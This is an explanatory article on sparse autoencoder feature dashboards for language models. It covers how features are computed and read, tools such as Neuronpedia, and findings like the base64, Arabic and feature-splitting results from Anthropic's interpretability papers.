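# Sparse autoencoder feature dashboards as a way to make discoveries about language models

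## What a feature dashboard shows and how it is computed

A feature dashboard is a page that summarises one *feature*, meaning one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small, separate network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into pieces a person might be able to understand. The dashboard shows passages of text on which the feature is active, a plot of how often and how strongly it fires, and lists of the words it makes the model more or less likely to produce next. A reader uses these to judge what the feature represents. Researchers have identified features for Arabic script, errors in computer code and the Golden Gate Bridge in this way.

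Most of the method comes from two Anthropic papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a tiny one-layer model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In some parts of the network, each number is the activation of one neuron. An obvious way to study a neuron is to find the inputs that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. Researchers studying image-recognition networks did this with a page of top-scoring pictures for each neuron, and feature dashboards developed from those pages.

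Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and knowing that one fired reveals little about what the model was processing. In an image network called Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

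The leading explanation is *superposition*. A layer with 512 neurons could hold only 512 concepts if each concept had its own neuron. It can hold many more if each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of all the neurons. Only 512 directions in that space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. These directions overlap slightly, so the concepts interfere with one another. The interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once, as is usual in text (hardly any passage combines Arabic, a DNA sequence and a software licence). Because each neuron takes part in many directions, it looks like a jumble when viewed alone. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after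 the fact.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition, but gave up because training for next-token prediction can produce polysemantic neurons even when there is no superposition. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. This is why researchers leave the language model as it is and use an SAE to find readable directions afterwards.

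### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Let **x** be the vector of *n* activations that the model holds for one token. In the one-layer model *n* is 512. The SAE has *m* features, with *m* usually much larger than *n*; the set of features that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, their main *dictionary*, has 4,096. An encoder turns the activations into feature strengths:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

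A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *W*<sub>e</sub> is a matrix with one row per feature, and each row works as a detector for that feature. The vector **b**<sub>e</sub> sets how much evidence each detector needs before it fires, and **b**<sub>d</sub> is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree *f*<sub>i</sub>, its *activation*. The column **d**<sub>i</sub> of the decoder matrix *W*<sub>d</sub> is the feature's *direction* in the model's activation space. Training adjusts all these numbers over a large set *X* of recorded activations so as to minimise

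$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The SAE could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every *f*<sub>i</sub> and lengthening every **d**<sub>i</sub> to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiplied each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty, and they report that product as the feature's activation.

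One linear step and a ReLU are enough to detect features, even though recovering a long sparse vector exactly from a short one is a notoriously hard computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple method partly because a more sophisticated algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot extract, whereas the model's own layers can do roughly the same computation as a linear step and a ReLU.

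Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dashboards may therefore leave out up to 35% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

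The autoencoder's loss depends only on the activations. Training gives each feature an index number but no name, so somebody has to work out what the feature represents. Because the loss doesn't depend on what the language model goes on to write, any sensible relation between a feature and the model's output is a finding about the model rather than a product of the autoencoder's training.

### The panels, one by one

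To make the dashboards, researchers run the language model and the SAE together over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens, taking ten from each document context and showing each with the four tokens on either side. The public site Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in all, as the source for its pages on one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. A smaller sample gives fewer examples of rare features. A feature that fires on 0.006% of tokens, a density listed on one Neuronpedia page, would fire fewer than 300 times in 4.7 million tokens.

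*Top activations* are the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Finding them only requires sorting passages by activation, and Templeton and colleagues printed examples from the top 20. The colour behind each token shows how strongly the feature fires there, from white for not at all to orange for the strongest. Most readers form their first guess at a label from this panel. The colouring narrows the guess because it distinguishes a feature that fires throughout a passage about bridges from one that fires only on the word "bridge". It can also reveal details that no label would mention. For example, many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the main Arabic feature in the one-layer model typically fires only on the second.

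The strongest examples are a small and unusual part of a feature's activity, and a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if a reader sees only those examples. Fuller dashboards therefore add examples from *activation intervals*. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum into 11 bands of equal width and sampled from each. A plain random sample would consist almost entirely of weak activations because they are so common. Sampling from every band lets a reader check whether a label that fits the strongest activations also fits those at half or a tenth of the maximum.

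The *activation histogram* counts the tokens at each activation strength, which shows how common each strength is. The bands don't show this, since a band with fifty firings gets as many examples as a band with fifty thousand. The histogram leaves out tokens with zero activation, which would far outnumber the rest. A separate number, the density, gives the share of all tokens on which the feature fires.

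Weak firings usually make up most of the histogram and are the least consistent with the label. To show how much they matter, Bricken and colleagues used a plot that multiplies the count at each strength by the strength itself, which they borrowed from earlier work on image networks by Cammarata and colleagues. Suppose a feature fires 900 times at strength 0.5 on assorted text and 100 times at strength 8 on Arabic. By count, 90% of its activity is off topic. Weighted by strength, the assorted text contributes 450 and the Arabic 800, so nearly two thirds of what the feature adds to the model's activations comes from Arabic. This weighting is well justified in a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the output grows almost in proportion to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is heuristic for deeper models.

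### Logit weights

Everything so far concerns what sets a feature off. The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens concern what it does to the output, and they come from a short piece of algebra. At its last step a language model multiplies an internal vector by the *unembedding* matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, which has one row **u**<sub>t</sub> for each token *t* in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the internal vector, ignoring for the moment any layers in between:

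$$W_U\,\mathbf{x} \;\approx\; W_U\,\mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\big(W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Each active feature adds a term to the scores. The vector *W*<sub>U</sub>**d**<sub>i</sub> holds the feature's *logit weights*, and the entry for token *t* is the dot product **u**<sub>t</sub> · **d**<sub>i</sub>. A dashboard shows the highest and lowest entries. The calculation uses only the feature's direction and the model's weights, not any text. The research group EleutherAI notes in a July 2024 post on automatic labels for features that this is equivalent to the "logit lens", an older technique that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were final ones.

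The one-layer model needs a longer product because its SAE works on the neurons of a layer with its own output matrix *W*<sub>down</sub>. The weights are **d**<sub>i</sub>*W*<sub>down</sub>π*LW*<sub>unembed</sub>, where **d**<sub>i</sub> is a row vector, π subtracts the mean and *L* rescales. Together, π and *L* approximate a normalisation step that the model applies before the unembedding. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the weights have no natural zero, and Bricken and colleagues shift them so that the median token has weight 0. As far as the approximation holds, a feature firing at strength 2 multiplies the odds of a token with weight 1 against a token with weight 0 by *e*², or about 7.4.

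The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens vary in how much they reveal. For one feature of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists "densities", "density" and "Density" as the most promoted tokens, with weights between 1.4 and 1.5. The most suppressed are "Swin", "serviceWorker" and "Alvar", which look like noise. Both lists are informative for another feature, which Neuronpedia labels "documentation links and related topics". Its promoted tokens include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and its suppressed tokens include "official" and "documentation". The feature plausibly fires just after the word "documentation", when a menu of section titles is likely to follow.

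Sometimes the promoted tokens are the only part of the dashboard that makes sense. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks. A language model asked to name the feature from passages where it fires found no pattern. The promoted tokens were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants, and given that list, the same model could label the feature as related to female pronouns.

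Bricken and colleagues also measured each feature's effect directly, using *ablation*. For each example passage, they ran the model up to the layer in question, subtracted *f*<sub>i</sub>**d**<sub>i</sub> from the activations on every token, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how the probability of each actual next token changed. A blue underline marks tokens that the model predicted worse without the feature, and a red underline marks tokens that it predicted better. The underlines show the feature's effect in that passage with the rest of the model running, whereas logit weights estimate its effect in general.

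### Labels and live tests

A Neuronpedia page usually has a short description of the feature at the top. A language model writes it after seeing the feature's top activations (the site's older documentation mentions GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4), and some descriptions have a score of up to 100 for how well they explain the feature's behaviour. Visitors can vote on a description or add their own. The model's description is a guess based on the top activations, which appear on the same page, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence for either.

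A text box is more useful for checking a guess about what a feature represents. The site runs the model and the SAE on whatever the reader enters and returns the feature's activation on each token. The other examples on the page all come from collected text, but in the box a reader can try text that almost fits a label and could show that the label is wrong.

Templeton and colleagues give a good example of such a sequence, carried out with their own tools. One feature of Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. They then tested whether it responded to typos in general by putting the same misspelling into an English sentence about directions, and it did not fire. It did fire on a division by zero and on an invalid input to a function,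 neither of which contains a typo. These results fit the label "errors in code" but not "typos", which would have seemed adequate after the first example. They add that they have not shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features also represent code errors.

### Three claims a reader may draw from a page

"This is the Arabic feature" can mean that the feature fires only on Arabic, that it fires on all Arabic, or that it makes the model write Arabic. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and different panels give evidence about each.

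The claim that a feature fires only on X is about *specificity*, meaning that X is present in a large share of the cases where the feature is active, or *P*(X | *f*<sub>i</sub> > 0) is high. Top activations, interval examples and the histogram all provide evidence about specificity, but measuring it requires an independent way of recognising X. Arabic script occupies known blocks of the Unicode standard, so Bricken and colleagues could score every token for their Arabic feature without consulting the SAE. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Its share was 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% above an activation of 5, so any single figure for specificity depends on the threshold for "active". More abstract concepts can't be identified by Unicode block, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic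 model, grade roughly a thousand activating examples per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). This method is workable, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a definition.

*Sensitivity* is the reverse conditional probability, *P*(*f*<sub>i</sub> > 0 | X), the share of cases of X on which the feature fires. The example panels are nearly useless for measuring it, because they contain only passages on which the feature fired. EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A page of its top activations would show "stop" in every line, and the label "stop" would pass any test of specificity, yet the feature would not fire on most occurrences of the word. Detecting this requires text chosen without regard to the feature, either typed tests or a separate collection of examples of X.

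Even such a collection is hard to get. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity because they know of no unbiased way to generate text about a given concept, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label. The measurement is possible for Arabic script. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the independent score, and this correlation reflects both sensitivity and specificity. It is below 1 partly because the feature misses some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. The sampled text contained five such misses, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

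"Specificity" here differs from its meaning in medical testing, where it is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Researchers who score labels often use the terms precision and recall, treating the label as a prediction of the feature. High recall means the label covers most of what the feature fires on, which is specificity in the sense used here, and high precision means the label applies only where the feature fires, which is sensitivity.

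No number of examples can establish the remaining claim, that the feature causes the model to do something. An SAE is trained only on activations, which carry traces of the text itself, so a feature could in principle track a regularity in the data that the model never uses. Logit weights are the first evidence that the model does use the feature, but Bricken and colleagues list ways in which they could overstate its role: the weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature may fire only where other features have already ruled out the promoted tokens, or the calculation may handle the normalisation step poorly. In a deep model, the calculation also skips all the later layers. Ablation avoids these problems for the passages it is run on.

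The strongest evidence comes from steering, in which researchers fix a feature's activation at a chosen value and observe what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues first showed what activated their code error feature, but stated that they had not yet shown any effect on behaviour, and ran a separate steering experiment. When they set the feature high on a correct program, the model invented an error message. Setting it far below zero on a faulty program made the model give the output that a correct program would have produced.

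### Where to browse dashboards

Bricken and colleagues published a browser for all the features in 90 dictionaries trained on their small models. Templeton and colleagues linked the features in their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet to pages with a larger random sample of activations. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders can read those pages but cannot test a label on their own sentences.

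The same layout spread to open models through free software. Callum McDougall wrote SAEVis, which Decode Research (2024) adapted in *SAEDashboard* to produce pages in bulk. According to the documentation, the code began as a replication of Anthropic's visualisations. The dashboards are published mainly on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin. The site had a little over 600,000 feature dashboards when its launch post for SAE researchers, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, appeared.

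In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia offers search over 50 million "latents", another word for features, and more than five terabytes of data. The 50 million cannot be a full count, because a January 2026 post on the site announced dashboards for more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models alone. That total includes features from transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that approximate what a layer computes. Visitors can search labels by meaning, enter a passage to see which features fire on it most, or steer a model with a feature. The models range from GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, to recent open releases such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million ordinary neurons from ten models, with explanations from volunteers, so a reader can compare a neuron's page with a feature's and see the neuron's polysemanticity.

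## Discoveries from reading examples closely in a one-layer model

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues published a dashboard for every feature they had found in a very small language model, and described what they learned from reading the dashboards. The model has one attention block, which carries information between tokens, and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, code and scientific papers. They then trained SAEs on about 8 billion sets of neuron activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 features, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072.

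A model this small writes poor text, but it suits the method. It probably has fewer features to find than a large model, SAEs for it take little compute to train, and each feature acts on the output almost directly because no further layers follow. Replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction from the main dictionary, which has 4,096 features, keeps 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and the largest dictionary keeps 94.5%. These percentages may overstate how well the method works, since recovering the last few per cent could require a very large number of rare features. Of the 4,096 features, 168 never fired in 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, which leaves about 3,600 features active enough for their dashboards to be worth reading.

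### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an image or a program, as plain text using 64 characters: upper-case and lower-case letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". The code at the end of a YouTube address is an example. Because such strings look random, a language model might seem able to do little more than recognise one and guess more characters of the same kind.

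In the 512-feature dictionary, a single feature covers base64 and seems to fire on every token of it. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, three features jointly cover the same tokens. All three promote plausible fragments of base64 such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp", so a reader who looked only at the promoted tokens would give them the same label. (The public browser lists them as A/1/2357, A/1/2364 and A/1/1544, where "A" is the model and "1" the dictionary.)

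The colouring on the example texts showed a difference between two of the features. One fires mainly on letters and leaves single digits uncoloured, and the other fires mainly on digits. It took a comparison of their logit weights to explain why a model would treat letters and digits differently in a string that is close to random. The weights are nearly the same, except that the digit feature has much lower weights for digits, so after a digit the model predicts that the next token will not be a digit.

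Bricken and colleagues trace this prediction to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer keeps neighbouring digits together, so it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the model receives "8" as a token by itself, the next character is not a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. The model had learned a pattern that exists only in tokenized text. In a random base64 string, the next character is a digit about 16% of the time, whatever came before, because 10 of the 64 characters are digits.

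The remaining feature fired on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 takes three bytes of data at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. In ASCII, the standard code that assigns a byte to each English letter, digit and punctuation mark, a space is 00100000. Three spaces become 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. The token therefore encodes six spaces in a row, which are common as indentation in computer code.

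This suggested that the feature responds to base64 that encodes readable text, rather than images or other data. To test this, the researchers decoded the top examples for all three features. Decoding works only if it starts at the beginning of a group of four characters, and an excerpt may start anywhere, so they searched each example for the stretch that gave the most printable characters. Such a search will find a few readable characters by chance, so the other two features provide a useful comparison. The top examples for the puzzling feature contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, and none of the top examples for the letter and digit features did. Long stretches are also unlikely to decode to text by chance. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so 16 random base64 characters decode entirely to printable text about seven times in a million.

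The model may treat these strings separately because base64 that encodes text is more predictable than base64 that encodes an image. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero, so the first character in each group of four must come from the first half of the base64 alphabet, A to Z or a to f. The evidence for this label is narrower than the evidence about digits because it comes only from the feature's strongest examples. It does not show what the feature does at weaker activations or how its predictions differ from those of the other two features.

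The smaller dictionary showed the general topic, the colouring showed which tokens each feature skipped, the logit weights showed the effect of the tokenizer, and the top activations included a token that someone could recognise. The last step, decoding, happened outside the dashboard and required a person who knew what base64 is for.

Someone starting from a hypothesis would probably not have found this. A common way to look for a concept inside a model is to train a classifier on the model's activations using labelled examples of the concept, but somebody has to think of the concept first. A researcher might well have tested for base64, since an earlier Anthropic study had found a base64 neuron in a different small model, but it would have been strange to test whether a one-layer model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data. Studying individual neurons would not have helped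 much either. The neuron whose activity best matches the letter feature has a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

### Checking the Arabic feature

The Arabic script feature was less surprising, but Bricken and colleagues checked it much more thoroughly. It is highly specific to Arabic except at its weakest activations, where only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic. This may be because the SAE learned a direction slightly off the ideal one, so unrelated text activates it weakly.

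To find out how the feature affects the output, the researchers first plotted its logit weights for the whole vocabulary. Most tokens form a large hump around zero. A small, separate hump far to the right contains Arabic characters and pieces of them, especially the bytes D8 and D9, which begin most Arabic letters in UTF-8. Unlike a list of the top ten tokens, the plot shows a gap between the tokens the feature promotes and the background noise.

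Ablating the feature then showed its effect on real text. In one short passage where the feature was active on every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting all the tokens in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. The effects were similar but smaller in examples where the feature was about half as active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

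The researchers also held the feature at the highest activation they had observed while the model wrote, a method they called pinned sampling and later work calls steering. They prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 separated by commas, which have an obvious continuation and no connection to Arabic, and the model wrote Arabic text. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists this result beside a similar one in which activating the base64 letter feature made the model produce base64.

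Towards Monosemanticity also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered a neuron that was already easy to read. Arabic script appeared only once among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, so someone browsing neurons could easily have missed it. The neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English, with Arabic a small part of it. A model can sensibly share a neuron among these languages because a passage is rarely in two of them at once.

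Other features fire on Arabic text that the main Arabic feature misses. One covers the prefix "al-", and another fires on the first part of an Arabic letter when the tokenizer has split the letter in two. A page about one feature can show which tokens it misses, but not which other features fire on them. To show those, the study includes a second display that lists every feature active on each token of a passage. Seen this way, the model has several features for Arabic script that cover different tokens, and the label "the Arabic feature" applies only to the most active of them.

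The researchers applied most of these checks to three other features as well: the base64 letter feature, one for Hebrew script and one for DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of A, T, C and G. For each they built a score that recognises the topic without using the SAE. The score is the logarithm of a ratio,

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{topic})}{P(s)},$$

where *s* is a short string of tokens. The denominator multiplies together how common each token is in general. For DNA, the numerator gives each of the four letters a probability of ¼, so CCTG gets 1/256. That is far higher than the probability of the same letters in ordinary text, so the score is high. For base64, each of the 64 characters gets 1/64. The correlations between these scores and the features' activations vary a good deal.

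| Feature | Correlation with score | Main reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first part of split letters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature probably covers the first part of split letters |
| Base64 (letters) | 0.38 | The score is also high for hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

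A low correlation can therefore mean that the score is wrong. Reading a sample of the cases where the DNA feature and its score disagreed showed that the feature was right in nearly all of them. On "TGG AGT", for example, the score failed because of the space. The feature also fired on the characters 5'-, which are not DNA but conventionally introduce a sequence. Ablation confirmed that this was useful, since the model predicted the sequence less well without the feature.

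Bricken and colleagues say that all four features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". For most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, no short formula can recognise the topic, so they relied on blinded human ratings and automated scores instead. The four cases show that an SAE can find features that fire on one topic and affect the output accordingly, but they don't show how often this happens.

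Others have repeated parts of the work. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom the team invited to comment, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model. He could interpret a significant fraction of its features, but more than half of them fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same detector, which he could not interpret, and on one input 95% of them fired together. A smaller student project, *Interpretable Analysis of Features Found in Open-source Sparse Autoencoder (partial replication)*, found features for full stops and for the Python keywords "for", "else" and "import". The "import" feature promotes the names of Python libraries such as numpy and pandas, which fits its label. The "else" feature fires on "else" in all its top examples, but the tokens it promotes don't usually follow the keyword, so the label may describe only part of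 what it does. The project also counted the features as highly sensitive because they fired on every relevant word in their top examples, but this is weak evidence of sensitivity.

### Feature splitting

Many features split into several in larger dictionaries, as the base64 feature did, and Bricken and colleagues named this *feature splitting*. As the dictionary grows from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384 features, the number of base64 features grows from one to three to many more. The new features point in similar directions, so they form visible clusters on a map of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues compare dictionary size to a "knob" that adjusts the resolution of a researcher's view of the model, from a summary to finer detail.

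One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. In the 512-feature dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The general mathematical feature also fires on words like "special" and "this", which can come before a noun phrase too. Because the tokens it promotes are mathematical nouns, "a mathematical noun phrase comes next" is a better label for it than "the word 'the' in mathematics".

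Splitting also explained features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contain many features that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This is odd because the model can learn what usually follows a token without using its neurons. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many features, each of which fires on words beginning with P in a different context and affects the output differently. On this reading, the single "P" feature combined several real ones.

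*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) takes the opposite view of the same example and calls dozens of features for the letter P undesirable, because they take up space in the dictionary without explaining more. It also shows how an SAE can split features that the model does not split. Suppose the model has two features, A and B, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. An SAE that learns A and B has one feature active on average. An SAE that learns "A alone", "B alone" and "both" never has more than one active, and averages 0.75. The second dictionary is sparser, although its "both" feature adds no new information.

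The penalty in the 2023 study favours the same outcome. If A and B have perpendicular directions of length one and both fire at strength 1, the penalised total is 2. A single feature of length one pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activations with a total of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE may therefore learn a single feature for "'the' in physics" even if the model represents "the" and "physics" separately and adds them together.

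Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility and thought that at least some of the combined features are real. If the model kept "the" and "physics" separate, its scores for the next token would be the sum of a boost for words that follow "the" and a boost for words common in physics. With a dedicated feature for the combination, the model can make sharper predictions than that sum allows. This is a reason a model might learn such features, but the dashboards can't confirm that it did, because a feature that merely merged "the" with "physics" would also promote "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

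Later theory has strengthened the case that the tool is partly responsible. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses the base64 features as its opening example and argues that methods of this kind inevitably split a hierarchy of concepts, whether or not the model stores one. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that a split may reflect structure in the model or may only improve the SAE's score on its training objective. Its example comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), in which Cunningham and colleagues, doing similar work in parallel with the Anthropic study, found separate features for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

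The discovery about digits holds despite this objection. SAE training doesn't use logit weights, so the lower weights for digits must come from the language model. It is still uncertain whether the model has a distinct unit for "digit in base64" or combines "digit" with "base64", and more generally whether the number of features on a topic is evidence of how finely the model divides it.

Splitting can also make a general feature's label misleading, because the feature may stop firing on some examples the label covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary with one feature for female names and another for "Lily". The general feature may stop firing on "Lily" and become a feature for "all female names except Lily". Researchers now call this *absorption*. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on "al-" looks like an early case. Absorption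 tends to get worse as dictionaries grow, so a larger dictionary can give a more detailed view while making its general features less reliable.

### A journal abbreviation in the training data

Some dashboards show more about the text than about the model. One feature in the main dictionary fires on "pone", and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi". These are abbreviations for journals from the scientific publisher PLOS ("pone" is *PLOS ONE*). They appear in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and the feature predicts the full stop that follows.

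The feature fires on 0.02% of tokens. These abbreviations make up the larger of the two humps in its histogram, so they must account for at least 0.01% of tokens. If the sample is representative, that is about ten million of the model's 100 billion training tokens. The feature's density made the Pile's strong leaning towards scientific text easy to notice, though nobody had set out to count journal citations.

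The same feature shows that lists of promoted tokens can mislead. Bricken and colleagues found it while comparing features between two separately trained models. The two versions fire on almost the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models, and the remaining weights are interference from other features that share the same neurons. In a dashboard list of this feature's ten most promoted tokens, only the full stop is meaningful.

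### Features that trigger one another

Reading two features' dashboards together can reveal a relation that neither shows alone. If one feature promotes the tokens on which another fires, the first can lead the model to write a token that activates the second. Bricken and colleagues compare groups of features linked in this way to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to the symbol they have just read.

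The smallest group is a single feature that promotes the same kind of text it fires on. The base64 feature in the 512-feature dictionary promotes fragments such as "Qg" and "zA", and it fires again when the model writes one of them. Names in program code such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE need two features. One fires on words in capitals and promotes an underscore, and the other fires on the underscore and promotes another word in capitals.

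Chinese text also has two features, though the division between them is less obvious. The tokenizer gives each common character its own token and splits rarer ones into a first and a second part. One feature fires only on first parts and promotes second parts. The other fires on both second parts and whole characters, because either can be followed by a whole character or the first part of a split one. This grouping makes more sense as a rule for predicting the next token than as a category of text.

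A group of four features produces simple HTML, with an opening tag, a line break, some indentation and another tag. Another group produces lines from internet chat logs, with usernames and remarks about Linux, presumably because the Pile contains many such logs. In one of the larger dictionaries, a series of features reproduces part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a standard disclaimer in software licences. The phrase must have occurred many times in the training data, and the features appear to store its exact wording, which is surprisingly specific for a model with only 512 neurons.

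These groups differ from circuits, which are parts of a network that work together inside it. The model learned each feature to predict the next token in existing text, and its training didn't reward features for working together. The features form a sequence because the text the model learned from has one. The neat diagrams also depend on a small dictionary. Most use the 512-feature dictionary, which has no feature for what follows when the model writes "href", the start of a link, inside an HTML tag. Larger dictionaries split the features in each diagram into many more, which makes the system much harder to draw.

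## Finding the right feature among millions: search first, then inspection

At one minute per dashboard, a person could read the roughly 3,600 active features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary in about 60 hours. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million active features, which would take 200,000 hours at the same speed, or a hundred years of full-time work. Templeton and colleagues, who published the Sonnet study in May 2024, looked at only a tiny fraction of them. They usually searched first for features that might be relevant to a question, then used dashboards to check the results.

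### Three dictionaries for one layer

All three SAEs work on the *residual stream* halfway through the model. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, so at the midpoint it holds the combined output of all the earlier layers. It is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. Templeton and colleagues also expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features.

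| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Left over (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Dead features never fired in the team's sample of ten million tokens, so their dashboards would have few examples or none. Some may just be rare, since a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would be counted as dead about nine times out of ten. Dead features also reduce the gain from larger dictionaries. The largest has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many that fired.

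### Searching with prompts

The team's main method was to give the model a short text and list the features most active on one of its tokens. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the largest dictionary respond to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including foreign ones such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke"
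- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The search returns index numbers, such as 34M/31164353 for the first of these. Templeton and colleagues had a language model write a label for each feature, which let them quickly see which dashboards were worth opening. All five features fire on the same word in this prompt, so telling them apart requires checking how they respond to other texts, either those on the dashboard or new ones typed in.

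The most active features often respond to a prompt's punctuation, syntax or individual words rather than its subject. To filter these out, the team used several prompts on the same subject and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They also used negative prompts, which were similar texts without the concept, and dropped any feature that was active on those. Sometimes they asked a Claude model to write the prompts, for example a range of passages about AIs pretending to be good.

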